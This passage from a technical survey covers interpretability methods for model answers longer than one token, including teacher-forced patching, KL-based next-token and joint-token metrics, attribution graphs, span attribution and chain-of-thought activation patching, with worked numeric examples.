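The researcher must also decide which positions to patch, because teacher forcing adds answer tokens to the prompt. The model predicts " Mar" at END and "isol" one position later. If the researcher patches a head only at END, the patch can affect "isol" only through what later layers carry forward to the next position. Patching the head at both positions tests its role in the whole answer, but requires the other run to have an answer token at the second position too.

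### Ranking a fixed list

Scoring a list of candidates shows whether the model would choose the right answer among plausible ones. In the Uganda example from Wiland and colleagues, the sentence with Kampala scored highest (−6.2), followed by those with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos Aires (−9.8). The text before the answer is the same in every sentence, so it adds the same amount to each total and doesn't affect the order.

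A researcher can divide each of these totals by their sum, which gives Kampala a share of about 65% and Bandar Seri Begawan 26%. Patching a component and recomputing the shares shows whether it affects the choice among the four cities. A component that raises the probability of all four by the same factor would leave the shares unchanged. But the shares depend on which cities the researcher lists, and a city left off the list gets no share even if the model gives it a high probability.

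Averaging over tokens instead of summing can reverse the ranking. If the sentence with Kampala has seven tokens and the one with Bandar Seri Begawan has nine, the averages are −0.89 and −0.79, so the wrong city scores higher. This happens partly because the later tokens of a long name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which raises the average without reflecting any knowledge about Uganda.

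This problem is worse in models like BERT. If a researcher masks one token at a time, the other pieces of "Begawan" remain visible and make the masked one easier to predict. Wiland and colleagues therefore also mask the later tokens of the same word, which is unnecessary for GPT-style models.

### Next-token and joint-token patching

The scores so far follow one or two chosen answers. Sun instead measures how much an intervention changes the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. He uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is

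KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*t*) log( P(*t*) / Q(*t*) )

where the sum runs over all tokens *t*. It is zero if the two are identical. If P gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 and Q gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.19.

Let P be the distribution of the unchanged model and P′ that of the model after the intervention, both for the same prompt. Let *t*\*₁ to *t*\*ₙ be the tokens of the correct answer. Next-token patching adds up the divergences at every step, after feeding both models the correct earlier tokens:

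NextToken = KL( P(*t*₁) ‖ P′(*t*₁) ) + Σ KL( P(*t*ᵢ | *t*\*₁ … *t*\*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ P′(*t*ᵢ | *t*\*₁ … *t*\*ᵢ₋₁) )

where *i* runs from 2 to *n*. Joint-token patching compares the distributions over complete answers:

JointToken = KL( P(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ) ‖ P′(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ) )

For two tokens this equals

JointToken = KL( P(*t*₁) ‖ P′(*t*₁) ) + E[ KL( P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) ‖ P′(*t*₂ | *t*₁) ) ]

where E is the average over first tokens *t*₁, weighted by how likely the unchanged model is to write them.

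Suppose the unpatched model gives probability 0.8 to " Mar" and 0.2 to " the" as the first token of its answer. A patch changes neither these probabilities nor the prediction after " Mar", but it changes the prediction after " the" by a divergence of 1.0. The joint-token score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. The next-token score depends on the correct answer. If the answer is Marisol, the score is 0 and the patch appears to do nothing. If the answer begins with " the", the score is 1.0.

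Next-token patching measures what a component does while the model is writing the correct answer, and joint-token patching measures its effect on everything the model might write. The two measurements agree when the model almost always writes the correct answer.

Next-token patching takes one run of each model per prompt. Joint-token patching has to consider every possible beginning, which for a three-token answer in GPT-2 means 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, two-token beginnings. Sun notes that joint-token patching requires approximations. One is to sample beginnings from the unchanged model, but the samples can miss rare ones. In the example, five samples would all be " Mar" about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the estimate would then be 0.

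Sun chose next-token patching for his addition circuits. Gemma-2 writes a sum digit by digit, so for 95 + 17 the metric covers "1", then "1" after "1", then "2" after "11". If ablating a component makes the model get the first digit wrong, the metric counts the error once, then scores the next digit as if the first had been correct. It doesn't show how the first mistake would have affected the rest of the sum.

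Both metrics use a divergence, which measures how much the predictions changed but not in which direction, so a component that helps the model and one that hinders it can have the same score. Sun points out that other measures can replace KL in either formula.

For open-ended text without a single correct answer, Sun proposes another procedure. The model first writes a response. The researcher then runs the model on the prompt with padding tokens in place of the response, saves the activations, and patches them into a run on the prompt and the real response. The padding run serves as the baseline, standing for a model that has written nothing. Sun used this procedure to study sports questions that Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B answered with or without writing out their reasoning first. The circuits were more alike across random fifths of the data when the models wrote out their reasoning. As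 he acknowledges, random fifths aren't real subtasks, so this mostly measures how much the circuit estimates vary.

### Tracing one output token at a time

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, this chain of thought can run to hundreds of tokens. Much of the 2026 work on chains of thought explains the output one token at a time and then merges the results.

One tool for this is the attribution graph, which shows how input tokens and internal features contribute to an output logit for one prompt. Building it usually requires transcoders, networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers using many features, few of them active at once. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the researchers swap in the transcoders, treat the attention patterns as fixed and add a term for the transcoders' errors. All remaining effects are then linear, so one backward pass gives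 the exact direct effects on one target logit. The researchers keep the 4,096 most influential features and prune the graph until it retains 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence. An answer of five tokens therefore needs at least five backward passes.

Some studies trace only one interesting token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds a graph for "Wait", a word reasoning models often use when they begin to reconsider. The graph attributes the word mainly to features for hesitation and features that respond to formatting tokens in the prompt.

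*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) covers whole chains with a method called CRV, which builds one graph for each reasoning step. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to reduce the cost. They wanted to detect reasoning text that doesn't match the computation behind the answer. For each sentence, they choose a few tokens in two steps:

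1. They discard the tokens that the model was most certain about.
2. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and keep the tokens whose replacement changes the sentence and the following predictions most.

They then trace back from the last of the selected tokens and consider only features at the selected positions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the number of traced tokens by 62.4% to 68.6% and the peak memory by 48.3% to 55.2% compared with CRV. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets on an 80 GB graphics card.

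The choice of tokens mattered. On a set of logic questions, the detector was right 69% of the time with both steps, 58% with only the first and 61% with only the second. The graphs therefore contain some useful information about the reasoning, but these figures don't show that the selected tokens are enough to reproduce what the model did, because a trained classifier produces the verdict from the graphs.

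With a gradient-based method, adding up the signed scores for each output token gives the same result as tracing the sum of their log probabilities in one pass. Tracing the tokens separately is therefore useful only if the researcher reports the scores separately or merges them in another way, such as taking the largest absolute score. If the signed scores are summed, a head that helps with " Mar" and hurts "isol" can score near zero because the two effects cancel, as can also happen when summing over positions in the prompt.

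Averaging can hide effects too. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores the influence of every earlier token on every generated token, then averages the scores between each pair of sentences. For a 20-token sentence and a 15-token sentence, the average covers 300 scores. If one score is 3 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.01.

### Attributing a whole response

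Span attribution starts from the whole answer or response and ranks the earlier tokens by their contribution to it. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for models that take images as input. The method first calculates how much each token contributes directly to each later one, then adds up the direct and indirect routes. Suppose an image token contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.8 to a word in the reasoning, which contributes 0.5 to the answer. The total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, of which 0.4 comes through the reasoning. A matrix formula sums all the routes at once, with a setting that controls how much long routes count.

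In one example, the model had to use a detail of a police officer's cap. That part of the image ranked 164th out of 176 by direct contributions, 51st when only the strongest route was followed, and 2nd when all routes were added up.

To test a ranking of tokens, Yuan and colleagues remove the highest-ranked tokens first and measure how fast the probability of the model's original response falls. They score the response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities under teacher forcing. The mean suits this test because the response stays the same throughout and isn't compared with a shorter answer. Across six benchmarks, their method improved on the alternatives by 18.0% on this removal test and by 7.1% on the reverse test, which restores tokens.

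*DeltaTrace* (2026) also computes one score per input token for the full response, but the scores are signed, so a token can count against the response as well as for it. Its extra memory use grows linearly with text length. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) follows attention from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. The method assumes that the answer occupies a definite place in the text, and according to the study, contexts of 16,000 tokens or more may add noise.

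These methods are useful for checking which parts of a prompt a long answer depends on. They rank tokens, so they don't identify the heads or layers of a circuit.

### Patching from the reasoning into the answer

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for attention heads that carry information from the reasoning to the answer. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 32 short math word problems. For each problem, the model writes out its reasoning in one run and answers directly in the other. Both runs lead up to the phrase "The answer is", which provides a matching position.

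For each token of the reasoning, Dura and colleagues patch one head's output into the direct run, at the position where the answer should begin. Every combination of token, layer and head needs its own run, and one token takes about 30 seconds on a single graphics card. If each of the 32 problems had 100 tokens of reasoning, the experiment would take about 26 hours. To reduce noise, they group the results by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers.

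No single head moved the direct run noticeably towards the run with reasoning, so the researchers patched the best three heads from each part of speech together, which did move it. Ablating the heads selected by one of their two measures cut the model's accuracy with reasoning from 65.6% to 0%, while ablating the same number of random heads cut it to 37.5%. The selected heads are not important only for reasoning, since ablating them also cut accuracy on plain sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34.4% to 9.4%, while ablating random heads made no difference. With 32 problems, each one accounts for about three percentage points.

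Dura and colleagues traced every token of the reasoning but scored only the first token of the answer, which they list as a limitation. If their version of Qwen-2.5 splits numbers into digits, as Zhang and colleagues found for this family, a patch that makes the model write 47 instead of 41 would receive the full score.

### When the patched model would write something else

Teacher forcing scores the reference answer even if the patched model would never write it. Suppose a patch makes the model prefer " John" to " Mar" by a wide margin. The researcher still feeds it " Mar" and measures how well it predicts "isol". A high probability there shows that the model can finish the name, which has nothing to do with the patch. Adding it to the score for " Mar" makes the patched model look closer to the original than its own output would be.

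Letting the model write freely avoids this. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaces the activation at the last position of a direct-answer prompt with one from a run with reasoning, lets the model generate its response, and checks whether the final answer is correct. This works for answers of any length, but it scores each patch only as right or wrong. A patch that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.40 may leave the score unchanged. Gradient-based searches can't use this score, because it doesn't change smoothly with the activations.

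Later tokens that follow almost automatically from earlier ones cause a different error. If the answer is Los Angeles, " Angeles" is nearly certain after " Los", so the circuit for the full answer will include components that complete this common phrase whatever the question was. A researcher can estimate their share by scoring "isol" after " Mar" in a sentence that mentions only Marisol. Heads that matter equally in this sentence and in the original one with two people are completing the name. If a paper reports the effect on each token separately, other researchers can make the same comparison later.

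### Current practice

Sun wrote in 2025 that almost all of the interpretability literature covered single-token outputs. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but recent circuit studies still mostly choose tasks with one-token answers, turn the question into multiple choice, or score only the first token. Scores for whole responses are more common in work that ranks input tokens, where the response stays fixed and researchers don't have to repeat the calculation for every head, as they would in a circuit search.

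The chart-reading study from September 2026 is an exception, since it patches activations and scores complete numbers. Its method adds little computation for answers of two or three tokens, so computation is a weak reason to drop them from a templated dataset. The stronger reason is that with answers of several tokens, the researcher has to separate how the model chooses an answer from how it finishes it, which isn't necessary when the answer is a single token.
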